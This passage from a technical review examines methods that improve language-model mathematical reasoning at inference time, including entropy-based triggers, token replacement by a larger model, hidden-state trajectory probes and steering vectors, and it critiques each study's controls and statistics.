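Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, did include a random control. They had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, write solutions to mathematics problems while Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, processed the same text. At each position they measured the disagreement between the two models:

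s(t) = −Σ p_base(v) log p_reasoning(v)

The score is high when tokens that are likely under the small model are unlikely under the large one. If the score exceeded a preset threshold and was well above its average over the previous 64 tokens, the large model wrote the next token. The small model then resumed generating.

Disagreement was very uneven and peaked about 5% of the way through the text. It overlapped heavily with the small model's entropy, so the researchers tried entropy alone as a trigger. The next table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

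| Setup | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Opening tokens only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| High disagreement | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| High disagreement | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| High entropy in the base model | about 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
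| 0.6B reasoning model alone | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing 4% of tokens, chosen where the models disagreed, had a larger effect than replacing 25% chosen at random or from the start. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens are replaced, and that choosing early ones isn't enough.

Shen and colleagues report that replacing 4% of tokens closes 91% of the reasoning gap to the 0.6B reasoning model on the eight-attempt measure. On accuracy, the same intervention closes 53% of that gap and only about 25% of the gap to the 8B model, which supplied the replacement tokens. With 13% of tokens replaced, the accuracy figures rise to 130% and 61%.

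The intervention also gives the small model abilities it didn't have. The 8B model has about 13 times as many parameters, and it processes all the preceding text before supplying a token. Of the replaced tokens the researchers could classify, a third were planning words such as "first", "but" or "check", compared with 1.9% in the base model's ordinary output. The rest were numbers, operators and other mathematical symbols. A single digit from the 8B model may be the result of a calculation that the 0.6B model can't do, so the gains don't show how much a change of course would achieve by itself. Replacing the same tokens with the small model's own alternatives would isolate that effect better.

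The researchers offer the entropy trigger as an approximation to the disagreement trigger that uses less compute, yet it reached higher accuracy with fewer replacements, and they don't explain why. Replacing a random 10% of tokens gave an accuracy of only 17.7%, so uncertain tokens do seem to be good places to use a stronger model.

Replacing 13% of tokens rarely did harm on the eight-attempt measure. Of 400 problems, 152 went from unsolved to solved and three went the other way. This measure can miss damage, because a problem still counts as solved if seven of its eight attempts fail. The required share of tokens also varies between models. When a distilled R1 model guided Llama 3.1 8B, replacing 3% of tokens closed 21% of the gap on the eight-attempt measure, and replacing 20% closed 91%.

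### A working trigger

SPREG uses a trigger that needs no second model. As Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *SPREG*, define it, a token counts as an entropy spike if

H(t) > μ + 1.5σ and H(t) ≥ 2.0

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of entropy over a sliding window of ten tokens. If the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.6, the first condition requires only 1.7, so the fixed minimum of 2.0 decides. If the average is 1.4, the first condition requires 2.3. An entropy of 2.0 nats is what seven or eight equally likely tokens would produce.

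A further check ignores slow rises unless the entropy reaches 3.5. When a spike passes, SPREG compares the model's predictions with those it makes from a neutral prompt, and exaggerates the difference for one to three tokens. It then waits 30 tokens before it can act again. (The paper's description of its experiments gives the multiplier as 2.0 instead of 1.5, so it's unclear which value produced the results.)

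On 1,744 problems, SPREG intervened 37,222 times, or about 21 times per problem. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 939 to 948. The paper emphasises a 20-point gain on AIME 2025, but this mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is six answers. Accuracy fell by a point on a set of graduate-level science questions and barely changed on most other benchmarks. The results don't include separate counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

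Wang, Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger misses confident errors. If the model gives "the changes cancel" a probability of 99%, entropy is close to zero and SPREG does nothing. Gates based on hidden states might catch some of these cases. Exaggerating the model's preferences can also suppress an unlikely token that would have led to the right answer.

### The shape of the entropy curve

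A single spike may mean little, but the pattern over a whole trace might predict failure better. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, count two kinds of event. A burst is a rise in entropy by more than a set amount over a fixed number of tokens. A rebound is a token whose entropy exceeds the lowest value so far by more than another set amount. They combine the counts B and R with the variance of the entropy:

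EDIS = ½(B + R) × (1 + Var(H))

Across 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, EDIS predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for average entropy. It also helped choose among finished responses. With 16 candidates per problem, weighting each candidate's vote by EDIS gave 60.6% accuracy, compared with 46.2% for a simple majority vote.

It's less clear that EDIS measures instability. Once a trace contains one almost certain token, the lowest entropy so far is close to zero and stays there. From then on, every token above the threshold counts as a rebound, even if entropy wasn't low just before it. The counts aren't divided by the number of tokens, so longer responses score higher. Wrong responses are often longer, and the comparisons don't include length alone as a predictor. The thresholds also need recalibrating for each model. EDIS scores a complete response, so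 it can't be used to locate where to intervene.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measures the entropy of sampled answers instead of tokens. After each step of a trace, Zhao samples five completions and computes the entropy of their final answers. The entropy is zero if all five answers agree, and 0.67 nats if three are 75 and two are 80. A trace is monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

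In a pilot on 300 grade-school word problems, Qwen 2.5 7B was right in 68.8% of monotone traces and 46.8% of the others. The gap was smaller in a run on the full test set of 1,319 problems (93.2% against 81.7%) and larger on 500 competition problems (63.7% against 30.4%). The full run is probably the better guide for word problems, because the pilot's overall accuracy was 63%, while the full run's figures imply about 89%. In the pilot, the total fall in entropy did not predict whether an answer was right, apparently because some traces converged quickly on a wrong one.

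The measure would make many mistakes as a trigger. In the pilot, it would have flagged 42 wrong traces and 37 correct ones, and missed 69 wrong ones. Some of its predictive power may come from length, because a short trace has fewer chances to break the rule. Ranking traces from shortest to longest did equally well on one overall metric, but less well when Zhao kept the same share of traces as the monotone rule. Sampling the answers also takes about 1,500 tokens per question, whereas token entropy requires no extra text.

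Other studies of token entropy find broadly similar curves. In *InfoDensity* (2026), entropy fell faster and ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones. But in two Qwen base models, incorrect traces on the hardest problems started with low entropy and then stayed flat or rose slightly. A trigger based on high starting entropy would miss them. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a sharp switch from an uncertain phase to a confident one, after which answers are stable and usually correct. An intervention would have to come before that switch to have much effect, while a stopping rule could use the switch as its signal to stop.

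### Uncertainty about wording

The main objection to entropy triggers is that entropy can be high when only the wording is uncertain. Suppose the model is about to apply the cut in the jacket trace. It gives "So", "Thus" and "Then" a 30% probability each and "The" 10%, and all four lead to a statement of which price the cut applies to. The entropy is 1.31 nats, but the choice doesn't affect the answer. A few words later, after "applies to", the model gives "100" a probability of 70% and "80" a probability of 30%. This choice determines whether the answer is 75 or 80, yet its entropy is only 0.61 nats. A trigger set at 1 nat would therefore fire at the first choice but not the second.

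Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these kinds of uncertainty. They make a list of connectives and formatting tokens, which they call scaffolding, and treat everything else as content. If s is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, then

H = H(s) + s·H_scaffold + (1 − s)·H_content

H(s) is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next, and the other two terms measure the uncertainty about which token it is within each kind. At the harmless choice above, s is 0.9 and the three terms are 0.33, 0.99 and 0 nats. At the choice between 100 and 80, the content term accounts for all 0.61 nats.

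In models with at most 3 billion parameters that were trained on mathematics or distilled from R1, scaffolding accounted for 26% to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of positions. The share of harmless choices could be higher, because a choice between "the price" and "this price" would count as content.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning, and most of the rest only varied the phrasing. Entropy can also miss turning points. *ARES* (2025) notes that "but" and "however" may have very low entropy even when they introduce a major change of direction. It found critical tokens more accurately by combining entropy over a short run of tokens, because uncertainty about a single word soon passes.

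However, connectives aren't always harmless. The most common words among the top 5% of tokens by entropy in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) include "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", and a model that writes "wait" may well recheck its work. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) likewise found that its entropy trigger mostly flagged connectives near decision points, and presents this as a strength of the trigger. Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective in a distilled model carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. The choice clearly affects what comes next, but some of that effect may be grammatical, and this measurement doesn't establish an effect on the final answer.

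### Comparisons with other positions

The objection would matter less if interventions at high-entropy tokens still worked better than the same interventions elsewhere. *Less is More* (2025) tested guidance similar to SPREG's with Qwen3-8B on 2024 AIME competition problems. Guiding only the tokens with entropy above 1.5 worked better than guiding every token, and guiding only those below 1.5 worked worse than not intervening. This may be partly because guidance disrupts tokens the model would have got right. In one example, guiding every token caused the model to repeatedly make claims and retract them.

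*Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) limited how much of the earlier text Qwen3-8B could attend to while it answered graduate-level science questions. The limit applied at about 19% of positions, either those where the model was uncertain (high-entropy positions) or a nearly equal share chosen at random. Traces averaged 12,508 tokens with the limit at uncertain positions and 10,226 with it at random ones, the latter close to the length under ordinary generation. Accuracy was 60.1% and 62.1% respectively, a difference of about four questions in a single run. Disturbing the model at uncertain tokens therefore changes its trace more, but does not necessarily improve it.

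*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shortened finished traces from six models and had each model answer from what remained. Keeping the sentences with the highest or the lowest entropy gave no reliable advantage over keeping random ones. Like deleting decorative steps, this tests only what the model needs to read. The result is evidence against entropy as a general measure of a sentence's importance, but it doesn't rule out using entropy as a trigger for intervention.

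## The path of hidden states during a trace

Token entropy reduces each position in a trace to a single number, so two traces with the same entropy can still have different hidden states. Researchers therefore record hidden states at several points in a trace and study how they change from one point to the next. If the hidden states in failing traces depart from the usual path, software might detect this and steer them back.

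### From steps to points

Suppose a model solves the jacket problem by writing "Step 1: 80 × 1.25 = 100. Step 2: 100 × 0.75 = 75. #### 75", where the hash signs mark the final answer. We pick one layer and record the hidden state just before "Step 1", "Step 2" and the hash signs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each state contains 4,096 numbers, so the trace gives three points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The path is the sequence of moves between them.

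In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this format on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared the base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each step number and layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the states before that step from all the others.

The hidden states for each step occupied their own region. Probes for step 1 were over 99% accurate at every layer, which is unsurprising because that state comes right after the prompt, where the text is always the same. Probes for step 5 were 58% to 77% accurate in the shallowest layer and passed 90% only after layer 6. The regions already existed in the base model, and probes trained on one version of the model were usually over 90% accurate on another.

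Reasoning training mainly made the approaching answer detectable earlier in the network. A probe at the shallowest layer recognised the state before the answer marker with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. A state at that depth depends mostly on the token itself, so the difference may partly come from what each model writes just before its answer.

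The regions don't depend entirely on the word "Step". When the prompt prescribed no format, the same probes still scored 83% to 93% at their best layers. The probes identify how far the trace has got, but a probe for step 3 doesn't indicate whether that step is a calculation, a check or a mistake.

### Where right and wrong solutions separate

In the instruction-tuned model, hidden states moved about as far early in incorrect traces as in correct ones, but less far at the end. The average distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 was 170.1 in correct traces and 169.8 in incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer marker, it was 115.0 in correct traces and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

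A classifier using these late states and moves predicted whether the answer would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. Classifiers using the first two or three steps averaged 0.61 to 0.63. Two studies of Qwen models found similar timing. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's correct and incorrect traces began with similar levels of uncertainty, but only the correct ones shifted sharply towards confidence near the end. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, the hidden states of a reasoning model also separated mainly near the end, while those of a non-reasoning model hardly separated at all.

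Sun and colleagues call this mid-reasoning prediction, but the best classifier's inputs include the hidden state just before the answer marker. Like the late probes in ChainSearch, it may be partly detecting the result of a calculation the model has already finished.

The signal also transferred poorly. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, 0.64 on general-knowledge questions and 0.60 on GSM8K problems answered in free form. The GSM8K result is the most worrying because the benchmark stayed the same and only the answer format changed.

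### Intervening only on predicted failures

Sun and colleagues used the classifier to decide when to intervene. When the model was about to write the answer marker, they either inserted text encouraging it to keep working or applied a steering vector. The vector was the average difference between the state before the answer and the states before the steps. Subtracting it pushes the model away from answering.

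The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

| Intervention | On every problem | On predicted failures only |
|---|---|---|
| "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| "Wait, let me double check." | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Steering away from the answer, last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
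| Steering away from the answer, middle five layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

The sentence starting with "Hmm" lowered the score by 36 points when inserted every time. The word "Step", which fits the prescribed format, lowered it by less than two points. Much of the drop may therefore come from disrupting the format rather than from the extra checking.

Gating removed nearly all of the loss. Never intervening would have scored 36 points higher than intervening every time, slightly more than the gain of up to 35.4 points that Sun and colleagues report for gating. A more useful comparison is with a gate that intervenes at random. The classifier flagged 12.3% of problems. Inserting the "Hmm" sentence on a random 12.3% would be expected to lower accuracy by about 4.4 points, whereas the gated version lowered it by 0.6. The classifier therefore helped choose where to intervene, though two of the four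 text insertions still lowered accuracy slightly.

The counts for "Step" show why the gains are small. The classifier flagged about 162 of the 1,319 test problems, and 90 of those were heading for a wrong answer. The insertion corrected 26 of the 90 and left 64 wrong. It also broke 14 of the roughly 72 flagged problems that had been right, so the net gain was 12 correct answers.

### Steering back to the average correct path

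The gated interventions act once, at the end of the trace. Sun and colleagues also built a method that can act before every step:

1. Collect the states before each step in correct training traces and compress them to 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
2. For each step j, compute the average compressed state μ(j). These averages form the "ideal" path.
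3. During a new trace, compute the distance from the current compressed state z(j) to the average, δ(j) = ‖z(j) − μ(j)‖, and keep a running total of these distances.
4. If either the distance or the total exceeds its threshold for that step, move the state towards μ(j) along the 32 most important directions.

The running total detects gradual drift. If the limits are 5 per step and 8 in total, three deviations of 3 each stay within the per-step limit but add up to 9, which exceeds the total limit.

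Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on six-step problems and from 67.69% to 75.38% on seven-step ones. It hardly changed on problems with five or fewer steps. At least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. The percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers on 171 six-step problems and 5 more on 65 seven-step ones, so the gains come from about 18 problems. If nothing else changed, accuracy on the whole test set would rise by 1.4 points.

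It isn't obvious why the method works. The average state before step 6 reflects how a trace usually looks when it is about to begin that step, but it comes from many different problems, so it can't contain the right next calculation for any one of them. This may also be why Nwadike and colleagues had little success with general correctness vectors in ChainSearch.

Sun and colleagues compute the path at the final layer. If they also apply the nudge there, no later layer processes the edited state, so the nudge can only change the probabilities of the next token. It might then mostly keep the model from stopping early or losing the format, which would fit the pattern of gains on long problems. This is a guess, but comparing the next tokens with and without the nudge would test it.

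### Controlling length

During generation, adding the vector between the steps and the answer shortens the trace, and subtracting it lengthens the trace. Length changed fairly smoothly up to a strength of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about 1% up to a strength of 0.4.

At strengths above about 0.8, the model got stuck in loops, repeating the content of its steps. The traces kept getting longer, but the model wasn't reasoning more. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of traces contained loops. Any study that steers for longer reasoning should therefore measure repetition as well as token count.

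### Long paths look less direct

Comparing paths of different lengths can create differences that have nothing to do with reasoning. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measure a path's directness:

directness = distance from start to end ÷ total distance travelled

A straight path has a directness of 1. In a random walk of n equal steps, the distance from start to end grows roughly as √n while the distance travelled grows as n, so directness falls roughly as 1/√n. A 100-step walk has a directness of about 0.1 and a 400-step walk about 0.05, though the steps are equally random in both.

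Harder problems produce longer traces, which made their paths look less direct. But after Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length, harder problems had more direct paths than their length predicted. Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts differed most clearly in competitive programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was +0.41 in the six reasoning models and −0.04 in the ordinary ones. On logic puzzles, the medians were nearly equal (+0.26 and +0.24), and on mathematics they were +0.05 and −0.11. The researchers only observed paths, so their results don't establish that a more direct path helps.

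Gjølbye and colleagues point out that analyses by step number don't address this problem. But the problem probably doesn't explain the correctness signal that Sun and colleagues found. Their classifier still had an AUROC of 0.847 after they balanced the lengths of right and wrong traces, and the number of steps alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.649.

### Comparing traces on the same question

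A correctness probe may only be recognising easy questions, which is harder to rule out. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four models and tested whether a probe could rank right traces above wrong ones on the same question.

Probes applied 15% of the way through a trace mostly couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect traces of the same question. Their average AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within them on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on harder mathematics, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task. For one distilled R1 model, the GSM8K figure barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. These early probes therefore seem to detect mostly whether the model can usually solve the question.

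Late states contain information about the particular trace. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe just before the answer scored 0.71 within questions on GSM8K and 0.83 on harder mathematics. So question difficulty doesn't fully explain the late divergence, although it may inflate the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues report.

He and colleagues also object to comparing traces by step number, because step 2 can set up one solution and complete the main calculation in another. Their method, PAIR, assigns step j of a trace with L steps to one of K phases:

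phase = 1 + round[(j − 1)(K − 1)/(L − 1)]

If a trace is divided into five phases, the steps of a three-step trace fall into phases 1, 3 and 5. For each phase, PAIR learns a direction that ranks successful traces above failed ones on the same question. On GSM8K with Llama, PAIR scored 0.76 within questions, compared with 0.63 for a probe at the third step. However, PAIR used the last phase in this comparison, so part of its advantage may come from reading the trace later.

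During generation, PAIR adds the direction for the current phase whenever the hidden state's score falls below a reference level taken from successful traces. It adds more of the direction the lower the score is, up to a limit. The results below are for Llama. The percentages are consistent with samples of 150, 150 and 75 questions, and the counts are calculated from those sizes.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
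|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 84.6% | 38.7% (12) | 3.3% (4) |
| Harder mathematics | 42.0% | 47.3% | 12.6% (11) | 4.7% (3) |
| Logic | 74.6% | 76.0% | 57.8% (11) | 17.9% (10) |

Correcting 12 answers and breaking four is a better ratio than most attempts to steer towards correctness have achieved. The numbers are small, and the two mathematics results would be statistically significant only when combined. On the logic task, PAIR produced one more correct answer overall.

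Right and wrong traces were easiest to tell apart in the last phase, but steering worked better early. On GSM8K, steering only in phase 1 raised accuracy to 83.3%, accounting for most of the total gain. Steering only in phase 4 or 5 changed no answers. Early steering can influence more of the trace. PAIR also steers at the final layer, so it directly changes only the next-token probabilities and affects later reasoning through the words the model writes.

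### Latent policy states

Phases divide a trace by position. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, instead look for recurring patterns in how the hidden state moves. They record one state per sentence, compress it to a short vector z, and fit a model that switches between several rules of motion:

z(t+1) = A(s)·z(t) + b(s) + noise

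Here s is the latent policy state, which determines the matrix A and vector b that apply to the next sentence. A table of probabilities describes how s changes over time. Some fitted states correspond to recognisable operations. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that managed uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks.

Harrasse and colleagues compared four reasoning models with the models they came from. Most consistently, the reasoning models had more "differentiated" transitions, meaning the next-state probabilities were further from uniform. The score for this depends on their other measures. If a trace stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves among K states fairly evenly, the score is p − 1/K. This formula matches the published averages for all eight models to within about 0.02. In two of the four pairs, p hardly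 changed and the score rose because the reasoning model used more states.

Better evidence comes from a test that fixed the number of states at five. The reasoning model stayed in the same state more often than its paired model in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four benchmarks. The difference also held on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair solved, where the average run in one state rose from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences for the 14-billion-parameter pair. Shuffling the sentences removed the switching model's predictive advantage, so that advantage depends on sentence order. But none of these controls matches traces for length or style, and reasoning models may simply spend more consecutive sentences on one kind of work.

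To test whether the states affect reasoning, the researchers nudged the base model's hidden state every 20 tokens towards the transitions typical of its reasoning counterpart. They used only problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, the smallest model solved 60% of its GSM8K problems at least once in eight attempts, and Llama 8B solved 46%.

The paper compares these figures with a baseline of zero, but the baseline is zero because the paper selected problems that the model had failed eight times. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight attempts without any intervention. A second batch of unsteered attempts would show how much of the 60% is due to luck.

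The states may be more useful for choosing between traces. PrefixGuard, also from Harrasse and colleagues, generates four partial traces and keeps the one that scores best on several measures of its path. It then finishes that trace and adds some restarts. It beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 points across all 12. The test sets had only 18 to 50 problems each, and the largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of 21.

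### Does the geometry change with scale?

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on law, science, code and mathematics. The main measure is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation between hidden states. From the smaller model to the larger, this number fell from 501 to 274 for law, barely changed for science (237 to 235) and stayed at 501 for mathematics. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises legal reasoning into a more compact form and leaves mathematical and scientific reasoning unchanged.

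The measure uses the state at the last token of the prompt, before the trace begins, so it describes how the model represents questions rather than how it reasons about them. Three of the eight conditions also have a value of exactly 501, which suggests that the analysis stopped counting at 500 components. If so, mathematics could have changed a great deal without changing the reported value.

Another measure, which does use the path, compares the direction of the overall move from first to last hidden state across traces. A score of 1 means that all traces move in the same direction. In legal traces, the larger model scored 0.94 and the smaller one 0.72.

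Anderson also found that, in every condition, each change in hidden state from one token to the next partly reversed the previous change, with a cosine similarity of about −0.4. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation. But states drawn independently at random around a fixed average would give about −0.5, so the result may mean only that neighbouring tokens have rather different final-layer states. The study includes no interventions and compares only two model sizes, from slightly different generations.

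### Task format or reasoning mode

A clear geometric pattern can also come from how researchers assembled their data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three datasets usually taken to represent deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the reasoning mode with 100% accuracy.

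Each mode came from a different dataset, so a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The datasets differ in vocabulary, layout and number of answer options, and the probe could have used any of these differences. When the researchers removed the effects of dataset, option count and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

That drop proves less than the title suggests, because the dataset label and the reasoning-mode label are identical. Removing one removes the other, even if the model does represent deduction differently from induction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may discard real signal. The experiment does show that this design can't separate mode from format. Separating them would require questions of different modes in the same format.

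The problem affects some of the earlier results more than others. Sun and colleagues found their step regions within one benchmark, and the probes still worked when the format changed, though their correctness classifier mostly did not. The problem fully applies to Anderson's comparison across domains, because each domain comes from its own dataset with its own prompt.

### What a random push does

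Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model from one supposed mode to another on up to 15 questions it had answered wrongly. The targeted vector corrected 40.0% of them, while 20 random directions of the same strength corrected 31.7% on average. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random directions doing at least as well as the targeted vector. With so few questions, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also ran with the model's thinking mode switched off.

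The 31.7% rate matters for every intervention in which researchers start from wrong answers, since any disturbance gives the model another chance to answer, and a wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right. The rate is probably unusually high here because the questions had only two or four options.

| Study | Intervention | Random-direction control | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Steering away from the answer or towards the average path | None reported | Shuffled step labels, step count, balanced lengths |
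| He and colleagues | Phase-specific correctness directions | None reported | Comparisons within questions |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Nudges towards the reasoning model's transitions | None reported | Shuffled sentences and state labels, problems both models solved |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Directions between reasoning modes | 20 directions | Removal of format features |

The controls in the first three rows mostly test whether a pattern in the hidden states is real, and don't test whether the direction of the intervention matters. Among the studies of answer belief, the one by Cox and colleagues did include such a control, using random vectors of equal length.

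This control matters more when a method is gated. PAIR and the average-path method push hidden states mainly when a trace looks likely to fail. Even a random push at those moments would disturb more wrong answers than right ones, so it might raise accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore a random push of the same size at the same positions.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for general behaviours with three controls: random directions of equal size, vectors built from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did. The real vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the controls' effects stayed near zero. The third control would be especially useful for reasoning traces, since vectors of equal size can disturb a model's output by very different amounts.

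## Steering backtracking, checking and stopping

The average-path method and PAIR push a trace towards states that are typical of successful traces, whatever the model is doing at the time. More specific methods strengthen or weaken a single operation, such as backtracking. On the jacket problem, a steering vector that suppresses rechecking might shorten the trace, but the model could still leave out the cut. Changes in behaviour, length and accuracy therefore need separate evidence.

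### Building a vector for one behaviour

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* describes the basic recipe, which its researchers applied to three distilled R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

1. The model writes traces for 500 tasks, with at most 1,000 tokens each.
2. GPT-4o splits the traces into passages and labels each one with a behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example or adding knowledge.
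3. For one behaviour, the researchers average the hidden states over the labelled passages. They include the token just before each passage, where the model is about to start the behaviour.
4. They subtract the average hidden state over all the text, and rescale the difference to the length of a typical hidden state.
5. They add the vector at one layer to get more of the behaviour, or subtract it to get less.

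Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the average state is (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 2) overall, the steering vector before rescaling is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to a state of (1, 3) gives (3, 2).

The researchers chose the layer by estimating how much the vector would change the next-token probabilities at each one. The best layers were near the middle. The researchers avoided the earliest layers of the Llama model, where the vectors mostly resembled particular words.

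On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them reduced all three. The study shows the size of these changes only in a chart and doesn't report accuracy. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty were moderately similar, so steering one behaviour may affect the other.

### Sparse autoencoder features

One reason for such overlap is that a passage labelled "backtracking" usually contains other things too, such as doubt, a restated clue or a new plan. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

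x ≈ b + Σ zᵢ fᵢ

Each direction fᵢ is called a feature, zᵢ is its strength in this state, and b is a constant. The states here had 4,096 numbers and the dictionary had 65,536 features, of which only 50 could be active at once. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent a single concept.

To find the features for a strategy such as backtracking, Fang and colleagues first kept those that most strongly promoted at least two of the strategy's typical words. This left 143 features in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 in Qwen3-8B across five strategies. They then steered with each candidate on a small set of problems and kept the one that worked best.

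The table shows how often steering succeeded on competition problems. Steering succeeded if at least two of three language-model judges rated the steered continuation as showing the strategy more clearly than the unsteered one. The "average" columns use vectors built from labelled passages, as described above.

| Strategy | Llama, average | Llama, feature | Qwen3, average | Qwen3, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
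| Re-reading the problem | 69% | 88% | 74% | 92% |
| Planning | 82% | 86% | 85% | 92% |
| Backtracking | 67% | 69% | 55% | 78% |
| Checking by another method | 48% | 76% | 51% | 70% |
| Trying a hypothesis | 34% | 41% | 52% | 65% |

The features did better in every row, though for backtracking in the Llama model the difference was tiny. There was no control with random vectors, which would also increase the use of a strategy in some continuations by chance.

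Fang and colleagues say that the features encode strategies rather than just promoting keywords, because boosting the keywords directly worked much less well. But in the main experiments they steered at the last layer, where, as with PAIR, a vector directly changes only the next-token probabilities. The features may have worked better because they adjust the whole vocabulary by suitable amounts. Features from other layers in the last third or so of Qwen3-8B also worked well, which is better evidence for their claim.

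They also tried to correct wrong answers by appending "wait" to failed traces and steering what came next, using a trained classifier to choose the strategy. This corrected 6% to 33% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark, and on average beat appending "wait" alone by 7 percentage points. They call this a 7% improvement in accuracy, but the percentage is of answers that were already wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, correcting another 7% of its 20 errors adds 1.4 correct answers. The test also doesn't show how many right answers the same treatment would make wrong.

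### Choosing the passages to learn from

Labelling passages with a language model takes a lot of computation, so some methods use keywords instead. SEAL, introduced by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025, treats a paragraph as reflection or a change of approach if it contains words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". It averages the hidden states at the start of these paragraphs and subtracts the corresponding average for ordinary paragraphs. Subtracting the resulting vector from the hidden states at paragraph breaks makes the model reflect less.

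Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the keywords mark behaviour that the model would repeat. They found 541 paragraphs containing the keywords in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on 100 mathematics problems, cut each trace just before the paragraph, and sampled ten continuations of up to 128 tokens. The behaviour didn't reappear in any of the ten continuations for 54% of the paragraphs, and it reappeared in at least eight for 36 paragraphs (6.7%). On average, it reappeared in 16.7% of continuations.

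Under their simplified model, each paragraph contributes to the vector in proportion to this rate, so the useful signal is about a sixth of its possible size. The 36 stable paragraphs average a rate of about 0.9, which would make the signal 5.4 times as strong. They therefore built the vector from those 36 alone. They also removed the directions that varied most between questions, since these probably reflect the topic.

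| Steering of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 | Accuracy, limit of 1,024 tokens | Accuracy, limit of 4,096 tokens | Words per response, limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 60.8% | 1,547 |
| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% | 1,103 |
| Stable paragraphs, topic removed | 50.4% | 78.4% | 1,008 |

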